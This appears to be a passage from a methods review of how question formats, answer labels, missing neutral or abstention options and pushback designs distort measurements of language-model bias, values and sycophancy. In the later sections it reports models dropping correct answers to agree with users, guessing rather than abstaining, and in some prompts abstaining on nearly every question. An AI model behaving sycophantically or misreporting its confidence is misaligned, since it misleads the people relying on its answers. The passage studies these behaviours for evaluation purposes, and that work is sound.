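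Their test of acquiescence turned questions with two options into questions such as "Wouldn't you agree that the United States is more united now?" Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, objected that a "yes" or "no" to a negative question is ambiguous. Later data support the objection. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, had eight current models judge short moral stories in six languages, starting each reply with "yes" or "no", and compared that word with the rest of the sentence. The two conflicted in 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" An evaluator who scores only the first word of replies to negative questions would therefore often record the opposite of the model's judgement.

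Braun tested five models on 7,602 questions about legal texts, 3,394 of them in English. Each question came in a neutral version with two options ("Valid" or "Void") and in several yes/no versions. In English, models answered "no" to the plain yes/no question 31–203% more often than they chose the equivalent second option in the neutral version. When asked "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", four of the five models also said "no" more often than they had chosen the second option in the neutral version. Braun concluded that models lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

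The published counts don't support this conclusion. Saying "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" means that the clause is valid, which is the first option and not the second. All five models said "no" here less often than they had chosen the first option in the neutral version. Applying the yes/no bias formula to the "agree" and "disagree" versions gives a lean towards "yes" in four models and almost none in the fifth:

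| Model | "Yes" to "Do you agree…?" | "Yes" to "Do you disagree…?" | Yes/no bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67% | 59% | +0.26 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 42% | 78% | +0.20 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 75% | 53% | +0.28 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 38% | 92% | +0.30 |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 57% | −0.02 |

In the English data, answers shifted from the first option to the second in every yes/no version, whichever word stood for the second option. The neutral version may have caused this because it always listed the same option first. A lean towards that option would have raised the baseline against which Braun compared the other versions.

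Newer evidence for a lean towards "no" is stronger. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, all 48 combinations of model and language leaned towards "no" on plain questions. The average lean was −0.11 on the paper's scale, or −0.22 on the scale used here. Its size depended heavily on the combination of model and language, so one correction would not suit them all.

Huang and Zhang found a much smaller bias, at most 6.6 percentage points on moral questions before any pushback. Pushback moved the bias towards "no". The difference may be because their models had already given an answer earlier in the conversation, which tends to keep later answers the same, and because a model's answers to most of their questions rarely varied.

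Wording can also reverse the direction in which a model leans. According to *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* (2026), many models say "yes" more often when the question contains a phrase that invites agreement. Some of this tendency is present before developers train the model to act as an assistant.

### Word, position, label and verdict

A model may lean towards "no" because it favours the word, the place where the word appears in the prompt, or the act of rejecting a proposal. Huang separated these causes by asking models whether they approved of an action and whether they opposed it, with "yes" printed first in half the prompts and "no" first in the other half. The average of the yes/no bias over the two orders measures the effect of the word, and half the difference between the two biases measures the effect of position.

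Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a bias of −0.91 when "yes" came first, so it answered "no" to almost everything. Of this, −0.70 came from a tendency to choose the word "no" and −0.21 from a tendency to choose the option printed last. When "no" came first, the two tendencies worked against each other and the bias was −0.49. An evaluator who only put "yes" first would therefore measure a bias almost twice as large as one who only put "no" first.

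This comparison can't separate the word "yes" from the affirmative verdict it expresses. To separate them, Huang replaced the words with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied the question, the meaning of each label and the order. If a model still leans towards approving whatever the question proposes, under any label and in any position, the lean comes from the verdict, not the word. This lean was close to zero in Sonnet 4.5 (+0.04) and the largest of any model tested in GPT-5.6-Luna (+0.42), where it also appeared with other labels such as 1 and 2.

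Yet Luna's ordinary yes/no bias was only −0.08, so it would have passed a standard check. A pull towards the affirmative verdict and a pull against the word "yes" may have cancelled each other. If so, changing the labels could expose a bias that the original format hid. Reasoning before the answer reduced Luna's verdict pull to +0.22 but left the ordinary yes/no bias almost unchanged, so the usual score would have missed the improvement.

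A small bias can also mean that the questions were too easy to reveal one. Huang describes the chance of choosing a course of action with an S-shaped curve:

*p* = *σ*((*θ* ± *m*) / *s*)

Here *θ* is the model's stance on the dilemma, from −1 to +1, and *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The size of the pull is *m* (not the midpoint of a scale), which takes a plus or minus sign depending on which answer the format favours. The smaller *s* is, the more abruptly the model switches from one answer to the other.

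When *m* = 0.2 and *s* = 0.2, the same pull has a much larger effect on a dilemma where the model has no preference than on one where its stance is clear. With no preference (*θ* = 0), the two versions of the question give probabilities of 73% and 27%, a difference of 46 points. With a clear stance (*θ* = 0.8), they give 99% and 95%, a difference of 4 points.

Huang's results include both kinds of small bias. GPT-5.4-mini without reasoning was close to indifferent on 17 of 18 dilemmas, yet the answer word had little effect on its choices, which is good evidence of robustness. Gemini 3 Flash was close to indifferent on only three, and the fitted curves suggest substantial effects that were hidden on the other fifteen.

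In multiple-choice questions, a bias towards a letter is usually hard to separate from a bias towards a position. *GYROval* cites one study in which the letter mattered more, and another in which 43 models favoured "A" even when the options came in random order. Shuffling the answers removes any advantage for a particular answer, but if "A" always labels the first option, shuffling can't show whether the letter or the position causes the preference.

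*Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026) had models write multiple-choice questions and recorded where they put the correct answer. Llama models favoured A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models B, and Gemini models B and C, while D was rare for almost all models. When the options had no letters, the correct answer shifted towards the first position. The letters therefore affected where the models put the answer, but the models also had a position preference, which became stronger without letters. The same models may have different preferences when they answer questions instead of writing them.

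### Correcting the answers afterwards

If the lean is constant, an evaluator may be able to measure it and subtract it. Bhatt and Ivanova (2026), in *RBCorr*, propose a simple version for readouts that compare token probabilities:

1. Choose about 100 calibration questions in which each label is the correct answer equally often.
2. Record the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to each label, and average it over those questions.
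3. On every other question, subtract each label's average from its value.
4. Record the label with the highest remaining value.

Suppose the average scores are −1.2 for "yes" and −0.5 for "no". On a new question, the model's scores are −0.8 for "yes" and −0.6 for "no", so the uncorrected answer is "no". Subtracting the averages gives +0.4 for "yes" and −0.1 for "no", so the corrected answer is "yes". The model leaned towards "no" less than it usually does, and the method treats this as evidence for "yes".

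Bhatt and Ivanova tested twelve open-weight models, which leaned moderately towards "no" on yes/no questions. The largest improvement they report from correcting for bias was on a reading test, where the base version of Llama 3.1 8B had given the same answer to about 91% of questions, although half called for the other one. The correction brought the split close to even and raised accuracy from 59% to 88%. On four-option questions, where the small Llama models only slightly preferred some letters to others, accuracy changed by less than one percentage point.

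The corrections rarely worked outside the setting where Bhatt and Ivanova measured them. The researchers counted the transfer of a correction to a new setting as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the reduction in bias and the gain in accuracy. By this standard, 22% of transfers to another dataset succeeded, and about 10% of transfers to another model or prompt format. On average, transfers between models or prompts slightly increased the bias. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a model's lean towards "no" on one benchmark to correct its results on another.

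Calibration is also harder for questions about dispositions, because they have no correct answers by which to balance the calibration set. If all the items are forward-keyed, a model's average tendency to choose "agree" reflects both the trait and the bias. Subtracting that average removes both, so a model that favours risk appears neutral. Using equal numbers of forward- and reverse-keyed items avoids this, because the trait raises "agree" on one half and lowers it on the other. But an evaluator who has such items can already separate trait from bias with the half-sum and half-difference, without access to token probabilities.

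Other methods change the prompt. *ABCD* (2026) replaces the letters with identical dashes and has the model write out its chosen answer, which a program matches to the options by meaning. This removes the bias from labels but not from the order of the options. *Rigel-Ladon* (2026) divides out the model's preference for each label and also averages over every rotation of the list. On two tasks with 20 options, the share of answers that flipped fell from 33% to 14% on one and 18% on the other. The model must process each question 20 times, once for every rotation.

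Rotating the options has no effect on a preference for the option that repeats the question's wording. In *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, models choosing between two lettered statements leaned slightly towards the second one (+0.05, or 55% against 45%). They also leaned towards whichever statement repeated the question's key term (+0.08), such as the one containing "wrong" when the question was "Was it wrong?" Swapping the two statements cancels the first lean, but cancelling the second requires asking the opposite question as well.

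## When the answer the model would give is not on the list

Evaluators can cancel a model's lean towards one option by reversing the question or shuffling the list. Neither step helps if the format excludes the answer the model would have given, because the recorded answer is then a substitute for it.

Five kinds of answer are often missing:

- a neutral answer, which treats the options as equal
- "don't know", when the model lacks the information to choose
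- "none of the above", when every option is wrong
- a refusal to deal with the question
- a qualified reply, such as "it depends on the patient's age" or a case for both sides

Adding a midpoint to a scale gives the model only a neutral option, and a model that doesn't know the answer may choose it too. In *Mind the Gap*, models that were given two separate neutral answers used them differently. Gemma-3-4B chose "Equal Preference" in about 70% of cases, while Qwen-3-8B mostly chose "Depends".

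A free reply often combines several kinds of response. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) asked ten models for their opinion on political propositions and listed four answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", without requiring the model to pick one. The researchers then read 100 of the replies that had not clearly chosen an answer. In 95 of them the model stressed that it could not express an opinion, in 63 it argued for both sides, and in 22 it argued for one side. Only 6 were refusals. Counting every reply outside the list as a refusal would have misdescribed most of these replies, including the 22 that argued for one side.

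### What rescaled probabilities leave out

A readout that compares the probabilities of the listed letters truncates the answer set even if the prompt allows any reply. Suppose the first token of a reply is "A" with probability 6% and "B" with probability 4%. The other 90% belongs to words that open different replies, such as "Both" or "Neither". The readout discards that 90% and rescales the rest:

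recorded probability of A = P(A) / (P(A) + P(B)) = 0.06 / 0.10 = 60%

The 60% figure is correct only as the probability that the letter is A when the reply starts with one of the two letters. But a model with 54% on "A" and 36% on "B" also gets a recorded probability of 60%, although it answers with a letter 90% of the time and the first model does so only 10% of the time.

Evaluators who rescale the probabilities of the listed letters can also record their total before rescaling, which shows how much probability went to other replies. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) used rescaled letter probabilities to compare models' overconfidence before and after a stage of training, and found an average increase of 9.3 percentage points. The increase was the same when Moon kept only the questions on which the letters held at least half the probability both before and after training,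 so the discarded replies did not produce it.

An instruction such as "Only answer with the label" also truncates the answer set, because it shifts probability onto the letters before the evaluator reads the probabilities. It may also change the letters' relative probabilities. Such instructions work better on some models than on others. When Röttger and colleagues added them, GPT-3.5 picked a listed answer at least 80.6% of the time, while GPT-4 almost never did. Llama 2 models complied with plain instructions but stopped when the prompt added that the user would otherwise lose their job. If an evaluator scores only the valid answers, two models' scores may therefore rest on different sets of questions.

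### From a slight lean to a firm preference

Suppose a model is almost indifferent between two outcomes and chooses the first 51% of the time when sampled at temperature 1. Greedy decoding (temperature zero) records the first outcome every time, so repeating the question doesn't reveal how close the choice was. *GYROval* asked twenty models 225 two-option questions at least 30 times each at temperature zero, and the answers hardly varied. It counted all the repeats of a question as a single observation, because treating them as independent would have made the standard errors about 5.5 times too small.

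Repeated sampling in both orders keeps the result near 50%. If the model also has a ten-percentage-point preference for the letter A, it chooses the first outcome 61% of the time when that outcome is labelled A and 41% when it is labelled B. The average is 51%, so the letter preference cancels out.

Averaging over orders doesn't make greedy decoding give 51% in this example. The model would choose whichever outcome is labelled A, so the average would be 50%. Without the letter preference, it would choose the first outcome in both orders, and the average would be 100%.

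Small samples can't distinguish a slight lean from none. With ten answers in each order, the standard error is about 11 percentage points. An evaluator would need around 10,000 answers for a one-point lean to be twice its standard error. For most purposes, it is enough to know that the model is close to indifferent.

### The dispute over the value of lives

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) draws the best-known conclusions from forced choices. It argues that large models have coherent values, some of them disturbing. For the main tests, the researchers wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They showed a model two outcomes at a time, and it had to reply with only "A" or "B". In most experiments, they ran each prompt ten times at temperature 1 and averaged the results over both orders of the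 two outcomes.

From these choices they estimated a utility for each outcome, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. In their statistical model, the utility of an outcome *x* varies around a mean *μ* with standard deviation *σ*, and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((*μ*ₓ − *μ*ᵧ) / √(*σ*ₓ² + *σ*ᵧ²))

Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. A 51 to 49 split corresponds to a gap of only 0.025 times the denominator, so this method does not turn near-indifference into a large difference in utility.

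To compare the value of lives, Mazeika and colleagues varied the number of lives, *N*, as well as the country, and fitted a curve for each country:

*U*(*N*) = *a* ln *N* + *b*

The exchange rate between two countries is the number of lives in one that have the same utility as one life in the other. For GPT-4o, a 2024 model, about ten American lives had the same utility as one Japanese life. The paper describes such results as deeply ingrained biases.

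Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the missing neutral answer was responsible. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between saving a person from one country and saving a person from another, using every pair of the same eleven countries in both orders, three times each, at temperature 1. One version of the scale had five points, with "No preference" in the middle. The other left out only the midpoint.

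With the midpoint available, GPT-4o chose "No preference" every time, so all eleven countries scored 0.50 on a scale from 0 to 1. Without the midpoint, some countries scored higher than others. Khan and colleagues concluded that the apparent preferences came largely from the way the question was asked.

A preference for one position can't explain the unequal values, because both teams averaged over the two orders. Mazeika and colleagues show why averaging matters by giving GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car. It picked whichever was labelled A. It picked $10,000 over the car in both orders, and the car over $1,000 in both orders. The researchers interpret "always pick A" as a strategy the model has learned for expressing indifference. But a preference for the letter A that is only strong enough to decide close calls would produce the same answers. Under either explanation, averaging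 correctly records the choice between $3,000 and the car as 50–50.

Chance can also produce a ranking. In Khan and colleagues' four-point test, each country's score is the average of 60 ratings. If GPT-4o had picked at random between the two mildest answers, the highest and lowest of the eleven scores would still have differed by about 0.07. Only a wider spread would be evidence of a lean.

Mazeika and colleagues have stronger evidence that the choices follow a pattern. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which the model prefers *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. GPT-4o's ranking of outcomes also stayed much the same across seven languages, rewordings, typing errors and different option labels. But all of these checks offered only two options, so they don't answer the objection about the missing midpoint.

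Consistent choices in such pairs show the direction of a preference but not its strength. A model that values all lives equally but habitually breaks ties in favour of Japan would choose the Japanese life over the American one every time. Comparing one life with one life cannot distinguish this habit from valuing Japanese lives more, so the four-point ranking could come from tie-breaking alone.

The exchange rates seem to rule out the possibility that nationality only breaks ties. If it did, one extra life should outweigh nationality, and the rate would be close to one to one. A rate of ten to one implies a much stronger preference. Khan and colleagues did not vary the number of lives, so their experiment doesn't test for a preference that strong.

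However, the exchange rate depends on two quantities: the gap in utility between the countries and the steepness of the curve, *a*. For one life against *N* lives, and with the denominator in the first formula equal to 1,

*N* = exp(gap / *a*)

If *a* = 1, a rate of ten to one requires a gap of 2.3, and the model would choose one Japanese life over one American life 99% of the time. If *a* = 0.1, a gap of 0.23 is enough, and the model would choose the Japanese life only 59% of the time. But it would also choose ten American lives over one only 59% of the time, so the rate of ten to one would mostly reflect the model's indifference to numbers. The paper reports that the curves often fit very well, but a flat curve can fit as well as a steep one.

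A direct test would offer GPT-4o a choice between, say, five American lives and one Japanese life, with "No preference" as a third answer. Neither study did this. Their results support only the conclusion that GPT-4o leans consistently towards some nationalities when it has to choose, and declines to choose between single lives when it can. The lean would matter in a system that has to rank patients without allowing ties, but it is weak evidence about what the model would do elsewhere.

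### What a neutral option can hide

GPT-4o's "No preference" doesn't prove that it values lives equally, either. Developers usually train assistants to appear neutral on controversial questions, and a model trained this way might choose the midpoint whatever it would do in a practical task. Mazeika and colleagues similarly argue that GPT-4o may deny preferring one country's people when asked outright, even though its choices over many pairs suggest such a preference.

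Pressure does not reliably uncover a model's hidden preference, because the model may just agree with the user. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion*, Nogueira, Bonás and colleagues (2026) had simulated users discuss 38 contested topics with 13 assistants in Brazilian Portuguese. The assistants often gave up their neutrality over five turns, but many then agreed with whichever side the user had taken. The median rate of this agreement rose from 50% when the user asked for an opinion to 79% when the user argued a case.

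*Mind the Gap* offers better evidence that forced choices contain some information. It ranked 16 values, such as privacy and truthfulness, twice for each model, once from direct comparisons between values and once from choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. It then measured the agreement between the two rankings using a rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones.

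When both the direct comparisons and the dilemmas forced a choice, the correlation between them for Llama-3.1-405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the direct comparisons allowed neutral answers and the paper ranked the values using only the non-neutral ones. The preferences the model expressed voluntarily therefore matched its forced choices in the dilemmas quite well, which would be very unlikely if those choices were random. The increase also suggests that the forced answers to the direct comparisons had added a lot of noise.

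Allowing neutral answers in the dilemmas as well reduced the correlation to around zero or below for many models. The method drops every neutral answer, and some models chose neutral answers in nearly all the dilemmas, leaving too few decisions for a stable ranking. The low correlations therefore don't show that those models have no values. The direct comparisons can also leave too few decisions. Sixteen values form 120 pairs, so a model that is neutral on 90% of them leaves only 12 pairs to rank all sixteen.

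A neutral answer is more informative if it depends on what is at stake. In the car example, a model that chose "No preference" at $3,000 but took the money at $10,000 and the car at $1,000 would be using the option to express indifference. If it chose "No preference" at every price, we would learn little about its preferences.

### Political and cultural leanings

Much of the early work on this problem used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 propositions, such as "all authority should be questioned". It places respondents on an economic axis from left to right and a social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. The test has no neutral answer. Röttger and colleagues found twelve earlier studies that had given it to language models, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice.

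Without such a prompt, all ten models in the paper's own experiment gave many invalid answers. Three of the four GPT models gave no valid answers, and even the model with the highest rate, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to only 75.8% of the propositions. Earlier studies that reported GPT-3.5's political position had therefore mostly measured answers it did not give by default.

The position also depended on small changes in wording. When the prompt told GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" the propositions, its economic score moved further left, from −1.5 to −3.2, and its social score became more libertarian, moving from −1.9 to −4.4. Such differences were larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the same test in 2020.

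Röttger and colleagues then removed the list of answers and asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B for short texts, such as a blog post about each proposition. On about a third of the propositions (19 of 62 for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral), the model mostly agreed in the multiple-choice test but mostly disagreed in its texts. These changes usually made the models look more right-wing and more libertarian. On the economic axis, 66.6% of GPT-3.5's changes and 70.0% of Mistral's were towards the right.

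This result is weaker evidence about missing answers than it seems, because the prompts for the texts removed the list but still told the model to take a clear stance. Also, no proposition changed from disagreement to agreement. A general tendency to agree with listed statements, or to disagree with them in the texts, would produce this one-sided pattern. The models would then appear to move right because most of the economic propositions affected were left-wing. The experiment shows that the measured position depends on the format, but not which format is closer to the models' political views.

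The studies that *GYROval* cites differ on whether closed questions exaggerate or hide cultural leanings. Their results may be compatible, because the direction of the effect depends on how a model chooses between answers it favors almost equally and how the evaluator counts neutral replies.

Suppose that, in free text, a model is neutral on 80 of 100 questions, takes the secular side on 18 and takes the religious side on 2. An evaluator who leaves out the neutral replies reports that 90% of its answers are secular. Under forced choice, the result depends on the other 80 questions:

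| How the 80 close calls fall | Secular answers | Apparent effect of forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 18 + 40 = 58% | Weakens the lean |
| All to the secular side, after greedy decoding of a slight lean | 18 + 80 = 98% | Strengthens the lean |

If the evaluator had counted each neutral reply as half an answer for each side, the free-text score would have been 58%. Forced choice would then appear to have no effect in the first case and a very large effect in the second.

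Neutral replies can be common. *GYROval* cites a spot check of an earlier cultural benchmark, CDEval, in which five of six free-text answers from GPT-4 favoured neither side. It also cites a study that compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text responses to situations. The median rank correlation between the two was 0.04. When the rankings are unrelated, the results from one format are not simply a stronger or weaker version of the results from the other.

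Some researchers prefer open answers because they give more believable results. *LLM-GLOBE* (2024) measured the cultural values of American and Chinese models with both ratings and open text. The models' ratings differed significantly from a 2004 survey of people in the two countries on every dimension, while the open answers agreed with it on some. *LLM-GLOBE* concludes that the open answers are far more accurate and warns that habits in using rating scales distort the ratings. That warning is reasonable, but a model's values need not resemble those of any country, so believable results are not independent evidence that the open method works.

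A midpoint also matters less for some questions than for others. Khan and colleagues had five models rate job applicants' cover letters that expressed opposite cultural values, using scales with four, five or six points. Only the five-point scale had a midpoint. The scale made a statistically significant difference on five of the six cultural dimensions, but the average ratings typically varied by only 0.03 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1. Unlike a cover letter, a choice between two strangers' lives gives the model almost no grounds for a judgement, which may be why every answer there was the midpoint.

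### Guessing when "don't know" earns nothing

In tests of knowledge, the most important missing answer is "don't know". A model can usually write it, but most tests give it no credit. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyses tests that award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention. An answer with probability *p* of being correct earns *p* points on average, while "I don't know" always earns zero, so guessing is the best policy however small *p* is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave at most partial credit for admitting uncertainty.

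Suppose a model can correctly answer 60 of 100 four-option questions without guessing. If it abstains on the rest, it scores 60%. If it guesses, it scores about 70% but also gives about 30 wrong answers. Because the scoring rule rewards guessing, those wrong answers aren't evidence of overconfidence. The model may have given each guess only a 25% chance of being right.

Kalai and colleagues go further and argue that developers who optimise models for such tests teach them to guess outside the tests too. As an example, they asked DeepSeek-V3 for a co-author's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. Since the prompt allowed the model not to answer, a missing option does not explain this result.

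They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in the prompt and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. Answering then beats abstaining, which earns zero, when

*p* − (1 − *p*) · *t*/(1 − *t*) > 0

and this simplifies to *p* > *t*. For a threshold of 75%, the penalty is 3 points. (The paper gives it as 2, which would set the threshold at 67%.)

### Adding an option to abstain

If the lack of a "don't know" option caused the wrong answers, a model that is offered the option and rewarded for using it should answer only when it is likely to be right. Moon tested this on twelve versions of four families of small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon told the models that abstaining would earn *t* points, a correct answer 1 and a wrong answer 0. Under this scoring too, answering is worthwhile only when *p* > *t*. Half the prompts also included the line "Reply with only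 your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the models abstained.

| Stated threshold | Without the added line | With the added line |
|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule | 4% | 54% |
| 50% | 24% | 93% |
| 75% | 20% | 91% |
| 90% | 19% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more often as the threshold rose. These models' abstention rates hardly changed with the threshold, but the added line raised them by about 70 percentage points whenever a rule was present. At 93% abstention there was little room for a further increase, but that can't be the whole explanation, because four other models abstained on only 38–66% of questions with the added line, and raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased their abstention rates by at most 3.4 points.

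An evaluator could therefore have called the same models reckless or extremely cautious, depending on one line of the prompt. With other wordings, at a threshold of 75%, the models abstained 9% of the time when the prompt asked for a short reply and 55% of the time when it replaced the scoring rule with an invitation to say "I don't know".

The models also abstained on some questions they could have answered correctly. With the added line and a threshold of 50%, they answered 7% of the questions and got 82% of those right. Moon then had the models answer every question and separately judge whether each answer was true. Keeping only the answers with an estimated chance of being correct above 50% left 46% of the questions, with 71% correct. But Moon had calibrated this estimate using the correct answers to the same questions. When it was calibrated on one set and applied to another, it sometimes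 did worse than the models' own decisions about when to answer.

Larger models seem to respond more to the stated threshold, though not as the rule requires. Moon cites a 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. At thresholds of 75% and 90%, all four still scored lower than they would have by abstaining on every question. In another study Moon cites, GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions at a threshold of 10%, where it should have answered unless it was almost certainly wrong.

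Abstentions can also be miscounted, because models don't always state them at the start of a reply. In Moon's prompts without the added line, 12.7% of replies declared an abstention in the first sentence. A language model that graded the full replies classed another 7.7% as abstentions. A program that searched only the first sentence would have missed more than a third of the abstentions and marked them as wrong answers. In three of the four model families, it would have missed almost all of them.

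## Apparent sycophancy

A model's recorded answer can change after a user objects even if the user's view had no influence on it. Random variation, a bias towards one word, or the position of an option can each cause the change.

### Flips without deference

Suppose a model always answers half the questions in a test correctly, and answers each of the others correctly 60% of the time. Evaluators often keep only the questions a model got right at first, then count how many it gets wrong after an objection. Suppose that, instead of objecting, the evaluator simply asks each question again in a new conversation:

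- right the first time: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 80%
- right the first time and wrong the second: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 12%
- flip rate: 12 / 80 = 15%

The model's accuracy is 80% in both rounds. The 15% arises because the evaluator kept the questions the model got right by luck and dropped those it got wrong by bad luck. An evaluator who counted both groups would report that the model gave up 15% of its right answers and corrected 60% of its wrong ones, even though no user had said anything.

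An evaluator can reduce the problem by keeping only questions that the model answers correctly five times in a row, which lowers the flip rate on the sixth draw to about 3%.

### What the matched control subtracts

In most tests, the model can see its first answer when it gives its second, and it tends to repeat that answer. Huang and Zhang found that models changed their moral verdicts much less often than they would have if each verdict had been drawn independently. The 15% in the example therefore can't replace a control.

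The matched control keeps the first answer in the conversation and deletes only the user's line of pushback. Subtracting the control's flip rate from the rate with pushback removes changes due to random variation, the repeated question and a different answer format in the second round.

The control doesn't remove every return to the model's usual answer, because an objection can make the model more likely to abandon a first answer it rarely gives. Huang and Zhang replayed first answers that the model had given in only a minority of its trial draws. An opposing opinion then raised the flip rate by 32.5 to 76.8 points above the control in nine of ten models, and the content of the user's message made little difference. These models were mostly returning to their usual verdict. The main tests therefore replay an answer from the side the model took in most draws.

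The form of the first answer also affects how often the model changes its answer in the control, where the user doesn't push back. When the transcript contained a bare verdict that the model seldom gave, the model abandoned it about half as often as independent draws would predict. With a written rationale added, it did so about 40% as often. A benchmark that records only a letter in the first round will therefore tend to have more flips that the user didn't cause.

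### Opinions and bare challenges

Huang and Zhang used their replay method, SycoLens, to run 762,018 controlled replays on eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The models judged whether the narrator's action in each of 240 short accounts was wrong or acceptable. Six of the models also answered arithmetic questions.

After the model's first answer, the user either asserted the opposite verdict or challenged the answer without naming a verdict, as in "Are you sure?" Each type of pushback came in several strengths. The model then answered yes or no, chose between two lettered verdicts, or wrote free text ending with a verdict.

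In free text, the two types of pushback affected different models. The table gives the increase in the flip rate over the control, in percentage points, for a fairly confident opinion and for the challenge "I don't think your answer is right."

| Model | Opposing opinion | Bare challenge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
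| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Ten models ranked in a similar order across the three strengths of opinion, with an average rank correlation of 0.82, and across the three polite challenges (0.88). But the correlation between a ranking from an opinion and a ranking from a challenge averaged −0.01. This difference between opinions and challenges was smaller but still present with 80 new accounts and reworded lines. A benchmark that uses only one type of pushback therefore can't support a general ranking of models by sycophancy.

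The measured effect also depends on the answer format. Models' rankings under an opposing opinion were similar in all three formats, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.93 between formats, but their rankings under a bare challenge were less consistent, with correlations of 0.30 to 0.63. The challenge moved Claude Haiku 4.5 by 21.7 points in free text but by only 4.2 points in yes/no answers. Restricted answers don't always shrink the effect, however. Claude Sonnet 4.6's response to a user who was certain was about 15 points larger in yes/no answers than in free text.

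With yes/no answers, the correlation between the opinion and challenge rankings rose from about zero to 0.65. An evaluator who used only this format might conclude that sycophancy is a single trait. Lettered verdicts gave a correlation of 0.47, but with only ten models, chance could produce a figure that high (p = 0.11).

### Pressure and the word "no"

When models answer "yes" or "no", part of their agreement with the user comes from a bias towards one of those words. This bias was small before the user pushed back. Pushback clearly shifted it towards "no" in 37 of 90 combinations of model and line of pushback, and towards "yes" in 9. The largest shift was 26.4 points, in Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the user was certain.

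Suppose a model judges an action wrong and the user then calls it acceptable. A model that changes its judgment to match the user's will answer "no" if the evaluator asks "Was it wrong?" and "yes" if the evaluator asks "Was it acceptable?". The bias is summed over the two questions, so if a 26.4-point shift toward "no" is split equally between them, the first question overstates the flip rate by about 13 points and the second understates it by the same amount.

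Averaging the two questions cancels the error unless one answer is already at 0% or 100%, in which case some of the error remains. Huang and Zhang therefore recalculated the correlation between opinions and challenges using only the questions on which flipping means answering "yes", because a lean towards "no" can't inflate the number of flips there. The correlation fell from 0.65 to 0.34.

Pressure may not explain the whole shift, because pushback that weakens a firm view can reveal an existing preference for one answer word. But a fixed preference would not explain why, on arithmetic questions where the models could still shift towards either answer, opinions pushed all six further towards "no" than bare challenges did.

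The lean towards "no" is rarely large enough to explain all the sycophancy. Half the shift matched or exceeded the change in verdict in only one of the 60 combinations of model and pushback where the answers to both questions could change. The lean is a bigger problem for comparisons between models, and for any benchmark that asks the question only one way round.

### Why undecided models flip more

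Huang and Zhang had each model judge every account 21 times before the test. An opposing opinion had an effect 39.7 points larger on accounts where at least four of the 21 verdicts went against the majority than on accounts where all 21 agreed. For a bare challenge, the difference was 36.5 points. Claude Sonnet 5's flip rate rose by 91.7 points on the ten accounts where it was least decided, compared with 25.5 points overall.

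A model's sycophancy score depends on how many of the test's questions are close calls for that model. If pushback adds 5 points on settled questions and 45 on close calls, the score is 9 points when 10% of the questions are close calls and 25 when 50% are. Using the same questions for every model doesn't solve this, because different questions are close calls for different models.

De Marez, De Bruyne and Daelemans (2026), in *Decomposing Factual Sycophancy in Language Models*, describe a flip as the crossing of a threshold. Their tests offer a true and a false answer, and they define the model's margin for the truth as

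margin = log P(true answer) − log P(false answer)

The push is the amount by which pushback reduces the margin, and the answer flips only if the push is larger than the margin. With a margin of 0.5, the model gives the true answer a 62% probability. A push of 1 reduces that to 38%, so the most probable answer changes. With a margin of 3, the same push reduces the probability from 95% to 88%, and the answer stays the same. Measured by the change in margin, the model is equally sensitive to pressure in both cases, but the flip rate is 100% in the first and zero in the second.

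The two cases still differ when we measure the change in probability instead of counting flips. The probability drops by 24 points in the first case and 7 in the second.

Differences in models' margins for the truth can mislead evaluators who compare how often models flip. De Marez and colleagues tested 56 open-weight models with 0.3 to 32 billion parameters. Instruction tuning, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, reduced flips from 23.3% to 16.3% on the same questions. The tuned models had much larger margins for the truth, but the push was not detectably smaller relative to the spread of each model's own margins. The tuned models flipped less because they were surer of the right answer, and the data don't show that they were less deferential.

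A flip rate can also fail to show an improvement. Among base models, the flip rate hardly changed with model size, but in 81% of comparisons within a model family, the larger base model still had a higher margin for the true answer after the pushback.

### Naming an answer

Two conditions being compared can also differ in how the user's objection is worded. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark, reported that models were more sycophantic when the user objected before the model answered than when the user objected afterwards. On mathematics problems, the sycophancy rates were 61.75% and 56.52%, respectively.

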